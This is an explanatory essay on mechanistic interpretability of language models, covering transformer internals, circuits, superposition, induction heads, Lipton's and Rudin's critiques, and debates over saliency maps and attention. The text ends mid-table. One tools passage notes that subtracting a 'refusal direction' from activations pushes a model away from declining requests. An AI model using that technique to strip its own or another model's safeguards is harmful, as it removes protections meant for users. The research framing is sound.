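# Mechanistic interpretability of language models: what it claims to explain, and whether it is yet a science

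## What does mechanistic interpretability try to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of research that tries to explain an artificial neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that produce it. Today it mainly studies language models, which take in text and predict what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The field took its present shape in 2020, in work on networks that classify images, and moved to language models the following year. Researchers still disagree about what exactly "mechanistic" adds, but they agree that an explanation must describe what happens inside the network, not just its inputs and outputs.

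### Why the weights are not enough

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone with the model's files can read every weight and redo the arithmetic for any input, but the files contain no explanation of what the weights are for. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

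One example is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 gives 2. A person might solve this with simple carries, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect, although they could see every weight from the start.

Even a complete translation of a model's weights can be too large to understand. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote the weights of very small language models as tables that list, for every pair of words or word pieces, how much the presence of one raises or lowers the score of the other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a single table has some 2.5 billion entries. They wrote that no algorithmic mystery was left, but that there was far too much for anyone to hold in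 their head, and compared it to the way one understands a large database. Sharkey and colleagues ask for more useful knowledge of the mechanisms, which would let a person predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). Each layer computes something at every token position and adds the result to the vector there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If *x* is the stream as it enters a layer, and we leave out a rescaling step, the layer does this:

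*x′* = *x* + Attention(*x*)

*x″* = *x′* + MLP(*x′*)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token. Since layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the output of every component so far. This lets researchers ask how much a particular component contributed.

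Attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer, move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and every earlier one, then turns the match scores into proportions that sum to one. It mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current position's stream. Researchers say the head "attends to" the positions with large proportions. Elhage and colleagues showed that one set of weights determines where a head attends and a separate set determines what it copies from there, so researchers can analyze the two separately.

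MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. They expand the vector, typically to four times its length, apply a simple non-linear function to each entry (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and shrink the result back. The entries of the expanded vector are the neurons. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and researchers often credit them with recalling facts. All the numbers the network computes, in the stream, the heads and the neurons, are its activations. Unlike the weights, they change with every input.

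### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that researchers claim represents something. For example, in some language models, one direction in the residual stream tracks whether the model is about to refuse a request. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces a circuit in an image network, where neurons that respond to lines and rough curves feed a neuron that responds to curves of one orientation.

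To find and test such things, researchers mostly use a handful of tools:

- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off the activations, such as whether the word at a given position is a noun or a verb.
- Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average. A researcher might zero one attention head and see whether the model can still repeat a phrase.
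- Activation patching replaces activations from one input with those from another. One could run a model on "The Colosseum is in", paste in some activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in", and see whether the answer moves from Rome to Paris.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour: adding the refusal direction pushes a model towards declining, and subtracting it pushes the other way.

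A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. Ablation, patching and steering are interventions, deliberate changes that show what the output depends on. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it supports causal claims of this kind. They include this requirement in their definition of a feature, which must be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept in question. The 2020 glossary by Olah and colleagues defined a feature more loosely, as any function that assigns a number to an input, and made the claim that such functions are meaningful separately. Even the stricter definition does not make a feature unique. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may be one of several structures in the model that affect refusal.

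### What the programme claims

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, drew three general claims from their study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, known as universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann published in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong.

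The evidence for these claims was uneven, though it was detailed for the curve-detecting neurons. Olah and colleagues generated images to excite these neurons and got curves. They also checked which photographs excited them, and when they rotated those photographs, the neuron for the next orientation responded instead. Then they built a replacement by hand, setting all its weights from their understanding of the circuit, and it behaved much like the original. As a general test of whether researchers understand a circuit, they proposed checking whether those researchers can predict what happens when its weights are edited. Their evidence for universality was that they had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image networks, which they called anecdotal. Universality matters in practice because without it researchers would have to start afresh with each new model.

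Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, extended the programme to language models in 2021 and compared it to turning a compiled program, the unreadable file that a computer runs, back into source code. Sharkey and colleagues break this reverse engineering into steps: take the network apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. Some definitions of the field have since adopted the comparison. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying a network's computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms".

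The comparison with a compiled program assumes that a trained network's weights have a readable equivalent. An engineer studying a compiled program normally knows that a readable version once existed, because somebody wrote the source code. Nobody wrote one for the network, so researchers also have to establish whether its weights have a readable equivalent.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

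A single neuron sometimes represents a single feature, but often it responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether a subtle visual property links the three and found none. Images generated to excite the neuron contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads are polysemantic too, so studying them instead of neurons doesn't remove the difficulty.

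The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Olah and colleagues arrived at the idea by tracing how InceptionV1 detects cars. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, no neuron detects only cars, and the car signal is spread across a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs.

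For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the other two. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −½, which the network can discard by setting negative values to zero. When two features are active together at strength 1, the reading along each is ½, half its true strength. The arrangement therefore causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since each takes part in at least two features. High-dimensional spaces can fit many more features per dimension with little interference, because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly so.

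That shows superposition would be useful to a network, but it doesn't show that language models rely on it. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding such neurons doesn't establish superposition. This matters in practice because the hypothesis is a main reason for using sparse autoencoders, second networks that researchers train to separate overlapping features.

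### A worked example: the induction head

Elhage and colleagues found a circuit of two attention heads, in different layers, that continues the text A B A B A with B, where A and B are any two tokens.

The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous position and copies the identity of the token there into the current position's stream. Each position then carries information about both its own token and the one before it.

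| Position | Token | Token before it (copied by the first head) | Matches a query for A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | A | B | no |
| 4 | B | A | yes |
| 5 | A | B | no |

The second is the induction head, which sits in a later layer. At position 5 its query comes from the current token, A. Its keys come from the copied information in the third column, so the query matches positions 2 and 4, which directly follow an A. The head exponentiates the match scores and converts them to proportions. If a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0, positions 2 and 4 together receive about 99 per cent of the attention, because *e*⁵ is about 148 and *e*⁰ is 1. Both positions hold the token B, which the head copies into the stream at position 5 in a form that raises the score of B as the next token.

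Induction requires the first head to shift the keys by one place. Without the shift, a query for A would match the earlier As, and the second head would copy A. Models with a single layer have no earlier head to make the shift, so they have no induction heads. They rely instead on fixed associations between three tokens. These associations have a flaw, which Elhage and colleagues identified from the weights. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

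They tested their account on sequences of random tokens, repeated several times, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The heads still attended to the positions that the account predicts. By the summary measure they used, the parts of the weights that should match a token with itself and copy it also had the form that matching and copying require. For such a small model, this is strong evidence, because it covers the mechanism as well as the behaviour, on inputs unlike the training text.

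The circuit explains why B becomes more likely, but whether B is the most probable token also depends on everything else that writes to the stream, such as the direct route from a token to its most common successor ("Obama" after "Barack"). The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had no MLP layers, which they called a major weakness.

Large models are harder to explain. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. Induction heads formed in the same narrow window of training as most of the in-context learning. They suggested that in large models the heads also match loosely, so that a word can pair with its translation.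 They graded the evidence for "most" as strong and causal in small models without MLP layers, but only medium and correlational in large ones. Because the weights of large models were too complicated to analyse, they also changed the definition, counting a head as an induction head if it continued repeated random sequences correctly. Passing that test does not show that a head works by the two steps above.

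### One output, one behaviour or the whole model

The question "Why did the model produce B here?" is about a single output. For the sequence A B A B A, we can answer it by pointing to positions 2 and 4 and the heads involved. We may also have to work out how much each mechanism contributed. For example, if "Barack Obama" occurs early in a text and "Barack" appears again, both the induction head and the direct route make "Obama" more likely.

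The question "How does the model continue repeated patterns?" is about a behaviour over many inputs, so one traced example can't answer it. The explanation has to hold across a set of texts, and researchers have to decide which texts to include. Sharkey and colleagues think this kind of question sets mechanistic work apart from older methods, which were used to explain why a model made a particular decision. Researchers in the field now pursue both kinds of explanation. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which should reproduce the model's performance on a dataset, from circuits for a single query. They add that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, and that behaviour over many generated tokens remains difficult to summarise.

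An explanation of the whole model would have to cover what every part does on any input. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they were "a very long way" from fully reverse engineering large models. Five years later, Barez and colleagues listed incompleteness first among the limitations of mechanistic explanations.

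## What did Lipton find wrong with claims of interpretability?

Four years before mechanistic interpretability took its present shape, Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that machine-learning researchers called their models interpretable but seldom defined the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the word had no settled meaning, in which case claims about interpretability may have a "quasi-scientific character". After reading the literature, he thought the second more likely. He gave examples rather than a count, so it's hard to know how common the problem was.

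### What a test score leaves out

Lipton was writing mainly about supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers and researchers then score it on examples it hasn't seen. The score depends only on the model's predictions and the correct answers. Anyone who sees a good score and still asks for an interpretation must therefore want something the score doesn't measure. For example, a company that automates hiring wants productive staff, but it also wants lawful and ethical decisions, and these legal and ethical requirements are hard to write into a formula that a training program can optimise.

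His clearest example is a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of dying and gave those with asthma a lower risk. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care most urgently would have treated asthmatics less aggressively, making the prediction false. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. To catch it, someone has to see that the model lowers its risk estimate for patients with asthma, and know enough medicine to find that odd.

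Lipton classed this case as a question of transferability, meaning whether a model keeps working when conditions change, including changes caused by its own use. People can also change the conditions on purpose. American credit scores depend partly on a person's debt ratio, which anyone can improve by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. FICO, the company behind the scores, cited interpretability as a reason for using a simple model, but borrowers can still game the scores.

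He found four other wants in the literature:

- Trust can mean several things. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, a good score provides it and interpretation adds nothing. If it means being comfortable handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. A model that fails where people would succeed still needs a supervisor.
- Causality matters to researchers who hope to read hypotheses about the world off a model, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer. Supervised models learn associations, though, and an unobserved factor may lie behind any of them.
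- Informativeness means giving people something they can combine with their own judgement. A doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper gets little from the bare name of a conference.
- Fair and ethical decisions need more than accuracy, which tells us little about whether a model that predicts reoffending discriminates by race. New European rules suggested that people should be able to contest automated decisions. For that, Lipton argued, an explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do.

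An explanation can meet one of these goals without meeting another. A diagnostic model that shows a doctor similar past cases may be informative, but it wouldn't help a patient who suspects racial bias.

### Three kinds of transparency, applied to a language model

Lipton divided interpretability methods into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which offers useful information, often without describing how the model works. Transparency can apply to the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or its training algorithm (algorithmic transparency).

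A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. We can check this for the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million weights, and producing a token takes roughly one multiplication per weight. At one multiplication per second:

124,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,600,000 seconds per year ≈ 3.9 years

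A person would therefore need about four years per token, without sleep and without counting the additions. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would take about 5,500 years. Lipton granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that opinions could differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Even if a week counted as reasonable, a person could finish only half a per cent of the multiplications for one GPT-2 token in that time. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, also fails the test if it has enough inputs, while a compact neural network might pass.

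Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, weight and calculation. A language model's inputs meet this requirement fairly well, since tokens are mostly readable pieces of text, but its weights and neurons meet it poorly, since a polysemantic neuron has no single intuitive meaning.

Even readable parts can mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model that predicts flu, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on what other inputs the model has. These invented figures for people who caught flu show how:

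| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Younger people | 10 of 200 (5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| Everyone | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 124 of 1,000 (12.4%) |

If the model predicts flu from vaccination alone, it gives vaccination a positive weight. Adding age as an input turns that weight negative. Both weights are easy to read, but anyone who saw only the first would wrongly conclude that the vaccine caused flu.

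Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. No such proof exists for large language models. Some researchers now use the term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 benchmark study, follows Lipton's three-way division but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open. Language models with published weights and code all meet that definition, but they don't meet Lipton's.

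### Looking for the parts after training

Mechanistic interpretability is mainly an attempt to achieve decomposability after training. Nobody expects to simulate a large model by hand. Researchers instead take a trained network whose built-in parts are hard to understand and look for other parts that are easier to understand. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as carving the network "at its joints". Neurons and attention heads don't seem to be the right parts, and neither do whole layers, because some representations may span several layers. Researchers therefore search for features.

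Decomposability is harder to establish for a language model's features than it was in Lipton's examples. Each weight in a linear model belongs to a known input, but researchers have to propose what a language model's features are. They then have to show that the direction they identify in the model's activations plays a role in the computation and that their label fits it. Sharkey and colleagues concede that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature, though they think even confused concepts can be useful.

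Lipton grouped attempts to uncover what a trained model's parameters do under transparency, though he said his division between transparency and post-hoc explanation wasn't absolute. Mechanistic interpretability can therefore count as transparency even though it starts after training, as long as its explanations are offered as descriptions of the model's computation.

### Explanations after the fact

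The first of the four kinds of post-hoc explanation Lipton described is text. One team trained a program to choose actions and used human players' explanations to train a second program to put the strategy into words. The second program learned to produce what a human player would probably have said, which may not be the real reason for the first program's actions. Language models write their own explanations, but these can be wrong too. For example, a model's description of how it added two numbers may differ from its internal computation.

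The second is visualisation. In 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka altered pictures to activate chosen nodes in an image network. Dog faces appeared all over the pictures, probably because the training images included so many animals. Olah's later work on curve detectors also used generated images, but building a replacement for the detectors by hand made it a study of how the network works.

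Local explanations cover one input at a time. For example, a saliency map highlights the regions of an image that would most affect the output if they changed, but moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A researcher can also explain a decision by example, finding the cases whose activations are most similar, much as doctors cite case studies.

Post-hoc methods can be useful, and if humans count as interpretable at all, they do so in this sense. But Lipton warned that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible falsehoods, deliberately or not. He compared this to college admissions, where decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

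### What followed from the taxonomy

Lipton concluded that the common view in 2016, that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, holds for only some kinds of interpretability. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent. To match a deep network's accuracy, however, they often need heavily processed inputs, and then the model's parts no longer have intuitive meanings. Deep networks can work on nearly raw data, and their internal representations offer more material for post-hoc explanation.

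He therefore asked researchers to define "interpretable" whenever they apply the word to a model. If they claim the model is transparent, they can show this directly. If they offer a post-hoc explanation, they should state its objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

He also warned that transparency can conflict with other aims. Developers might win doctors' trust by using only transparent models, yet patients could be worse off if an opaque model predicts better. He therefore argued that developers should check that a demand for transparency is justified before giving up accuracy for it.

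Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, returned to the question of who wants interpretability and what they want from it. A linear model is interpretable in that it is simple, but it doesn't explain which dynamics in the world it depends on. A human decision-maker isn't simple, but can usually give that kind of explanation. More broadly, he objected that researchers keep saying doctors need explanations, though few have asked doctors what they want.

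### Testing explanations on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a way to supply the missing evidence. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. Like Lipton, they thought the need for it comes from goals that nobody can fully specify. They called this problem incompleteness and distinguished it from uncertainty. An engineer can quantify the uncertainty in a missile's estimated location, but can't list every way a loan model might be unfair. They thought no explanation was necessary where mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that a system works. One of their examples was sorting mail by postal code.

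They then set out three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Who takes part | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People doing the real task, usually experts | Whether, say, doctors make better diagnoses with the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people, on a simplified task | Whether, say, they can predict the model's output from the explanation and the input |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal stand-in for quality, such as how few terms a model has |

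Their main rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. If researchers say that an explanation helps doctors, they should test it with doctors, or at least on a closely related task. A count of a model's terms is good evidence only if earlier experiments have shown that people better understand models with fewer terms.

Predicting the output from an explanation is close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding a network. It is an imperfect test, though, because an explanation can help someone predict the output while misdescribing how the model produced it. Using language models instead of people to make the predictions is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation helped.

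### Building models that need no explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives an example of a good prediction with a bad explanation. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race was a factor in their model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match the scores of one that never takes race as an input. Rudin doesn't claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that ProPublica's model couldn't show whether it does.

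For high-stakes decisions she wants developers to build interpretable models from the start. In place of COMPAS she offers a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. It predicts an arrest within two years in any of these cases:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

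On data from Broward County, Florida, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

where *λ* is the price of a rule. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her evidence is strongest for structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns. In a project predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance, and her team gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. She grants that interpretability is harder even to define for images. Her alternative of using interpretable models is not yet practical for language models. Sharkey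 and colleagues reported in 2025 that many attempts to train networks with interpretable activations had reduced performance, and that superposition had still occurred.

Rudin also argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. I think this is less damaging to mechanistic interpretability than it sounds. By "explanation" she means a second model that replicates most of the original's outputs. A circuit is a claim about the original model's own parts, and it can leave things out without being wrong about what it covers. For example, the account of the induction head covers only one influence on the next token, but researchers can still test it. If someone found a complete and readable account of a network, Rudin would count the network itself as interpretable.

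### Does the word need one definition?

Some philosophers think the debate has confused explanation with understanding. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable, because one can deduce the output from the input, every weight and the rules of the arithmetic. Such a deduction satisfies a classic account of explanation from the 1940s, however long it is. In their view, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, as with Elhage and colleagues' tables with billions of entries, and interpretation is the process of turning it into one that people understand better. Erasmus and colleagues admit that this notion of explanation is very permissive.

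Others doubt that a definition is the right goal. Erasmus and colleagues report that the philosopher Krishnan argues that the search for a definition makes transparency look like the only solution to problems that have other solutions. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposes starting from what helps people understand a model and relaxing the requirement that an explanation be strictly true. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, holds that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may undermine efforts to make sure the model generalises and to help clinicians make good decisions with it.

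Most of this is compatible with Lipton, who asked researchers to say which definition of interpretability they were using, not to settle on a single one. Stating a purpose can partly substitute for stating a definition, if the purpose is precise enough to test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a vague appeal to usefulness lets researchers claim success on easy proxies.

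### Which demands later work met

Researchers have only partly met the demand for definitions. Some surveys of mechanistic interpretability, such as the one by Barez and colleagues, now define their terms, but *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) still found no agreement across the wider field on what "explainability" or "interpretability" means.

Ablation and patching give direct evidence about how a model works, which is the kind of support Lipton wanted for claims of transparency. His 2016 criticism therefore doesn't apply unchanged to the best circuit studies.

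Researchers have done the least to meet the demand to find out what people need. In research on language, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reported that application-grounded tests were rare because they take a long time and apply to only one use. Not every study needs such a test, since Doshi-Velez and Kim accept scientific understanding as a reason for wanting an explanation, and the work on induction heads can be justified on those grounds. But when researchers claim that an explanation makes a model safer or helps a doctor, they should test it in that setting under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule.

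## What does the word "mechanistic" mean in this research?

Researchers use "mechanistic" for some studies that find no mechanism, and withhold it from some that do. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, sorted the uses they found into four:

- The narrow technical use covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
- The broad technical use covers any research that describes a network's internals, including its weights or activations.
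- The narrow cultural use covers whatever comes from one community, which grew up around Chris Olah's work on circuits and the AI safety movement.
- The broad cultural use covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

A causal mechanism here is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects) in a lawlike way. To meet the narrow technical definition, researchers must find such functions among the network's internal representations and use them to explain at least part of how the network gets from input to output. Behavioural testing doesn't qualify, because it can show that changing a prompt changes the answer but not what happens inside the network in between. Describing which inputs a neuron responds to doesn't qualify either, because it describes the network's internals without establishing cause and effect.

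### A complete path from input to output

Some researchers who work on causal methods, including Atticus Geiger and Aaron Mueller, want a stricter definition. They would call an explanation mechanistic only if it traces a complete causal path from the input to the output through the internal representations.

Induction heads, the attention heads that continue A B A B A with B, fail this test. Saphra and Wiegreffe object that the heads are only one component on the path from input to output. A complete explanation would also have to cover how the model recognizes the input as a repeating two-token pattern, and how attending to the earlier tokens leads it to predict B.

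How much is missing depends on the model. In the two-layer models without MLP layers that Elhage and colleagues analysed, matching one A with another is enough to find the pattern, and the weights show how copying B raises its score. What is missing there is mostly the other influences on the next token. Much more is missing in large models, because researchers identified the heads by their behaviour and never worked out the rest of the path.

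The stricter definition would exclude most early work in the field, and few researchers had adopted it in 2024. It also requires a complete explanation, but people usually explain an event by its nearest causes because a full list would be useless to them. Researchers who want to explain the whole causal path therefore have to simplify it another way, usually through causal abstraction, which represents the detailed network as a simple algorithm.

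### Three studies under each definition

Suppose one researcher trains a probe to read parts of speech off a model's activations. A second pastes activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, and the answer changes from Rome to Paris. A third changes the applicant's name in a prompt and checks whether the model still recommends hiring. The definitions classify them as follows:

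| Definition | Probe | Patching experiment | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete causal path | No | Not on its own | No |
| Narrow technical | No | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Depends on the researcher | Depends on the researcher | Depends on the researcher |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to interpret the model |

The "yes" for patching under the narrow technical definition is a little generous. One successful patch shows that some activations affect the answer, but not what function the network computes with them. The probe could move up a row if the researcher also changed the activations along the probe's direction and the model's output changed as predicted.

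Under the narrow cultural definition, whether an experiment counts as mechanistic can depend on who runs it, so readers learn nothing about the evidence from the label.

### A word coined against saliency maps

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", and he and his colleagues at OpenAI first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles published from March 2020 to April 2021. Machine learning research then dealt mostly with images. At ICML 2020, one of the field's main conferences, more than three times as many papers cited the leading computer-vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. Interpreting an image network mostly meant making saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision. Olah has since confirmed that he wanted a name that would distinguish circuit analysis from these maps, which many researchers had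 begun to distrust.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had given them a good reason. The simplest saliency method takes the gradient

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

where *x* is the image and *S* is the network's score for a class. Each entry measures how much the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values as the calculation passes back through the network's non-linear steps.

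If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying the learning should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each step. Second, they trained a new network on images whose labels had been shuffled. It reached over 95 per cent accuracy on those images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new ones.

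Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers of weights the team randomised. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no trained network.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the input, and the team found that judging these maps by eye could mislead. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had lost their weights, though the pattern of pixels counting for and against the decision no longer resembled the original. This is partly because a black pixel has the value 0, so its product with the gradient is 0 whatever the network has learned. A white digit on a black background will therefore stand out in almost any network's map.

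Whether a method passed the sanity checks turned out to depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The study still supported the basic principle that a method can't explain a model if its output doesn't depend on that model. This is only a minimum requirement, because a map can pass and still be wrong. Nobody has a set of correct maps to compare it with.

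Circuit analysis avoids guided backpropagation's particular fault when researchers read the weights directly or intervene on the network. But the requirement applies to any method whose results people judge by how sensible they look. For example, even if a sparse autoencoder's features have convincing labels, we still need to know whether features from a network with random weights would look just as convincing. Mechanistic researchers have also returned to gradient-based attribution, which blurs the contrast Olah's term was meant to draw.

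### An older community was already studying language models

Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021. Their programme had been new in computer vision, but researchers working on language had been publishing analyses of what networks represent since about 2016. Those researchers held their first workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the main conference in computational linguistics gave it its own track in 2020. The researchers had linked behaviour to neurons, layers and attention, often checking the links with interventions, and had argued at length about what their evidence proved, most publicly about attention.

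Attention weights seem to explain a model's output because they show how much weight the model gives each part of its input. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether they do, mainly on recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then combine the results through a single layer of attention. They used eight classification datasets, including film reviews and hospital records, and two question-answering datasets.

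Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and how much the output changes if the word is left out. They used a rank correlation, for which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On film reviews from IMDb, attention correlated with the gradient at 0.37 and with leaving words out at about 0.3. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradient on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent step caused the low correlations. It mixes information from the whole text into the vector at each word, so attention to a position isn't necessarily attention to the word there.

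Next they asked whether different attention would have produced a different prediction. They searched for attention weights as far as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found very different ones. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They moved the attention to "was" and got the same prediction.

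A small example shows how this can happen. The models combine the vectors *h* at each word using attention weights *α*, and then compute

prediction = *σ*(*α*₁*s*₁ + *α*₂*s*₂ + … )

where *s* is the score that each word's vector would receive alone and *σ* squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 2 and −1. Attention of 0.9, 0 and 0.1 gives a total of 1.7 and a prediction of about 0.85. Attention of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 gives exactly the same, although the "explanation" has moved to another word. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves a great deal of room for such exchanges.

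Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed their second experiment. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

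They ran four tests. In the first, they forced the model to attend equally to every word. This hardly affected performance on two news datasets. On one, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both datasets because a model that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. In the second, they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies between runs. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative attention patterns that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less surprising.

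For the third test they trained a simpler model that saw each word without its context, and gave it fixed attention weights from various sources. The fourth produced one of those sources. They trained a complete adversary, a network that imitated the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. These are the F1 scores of the simpler model:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
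|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
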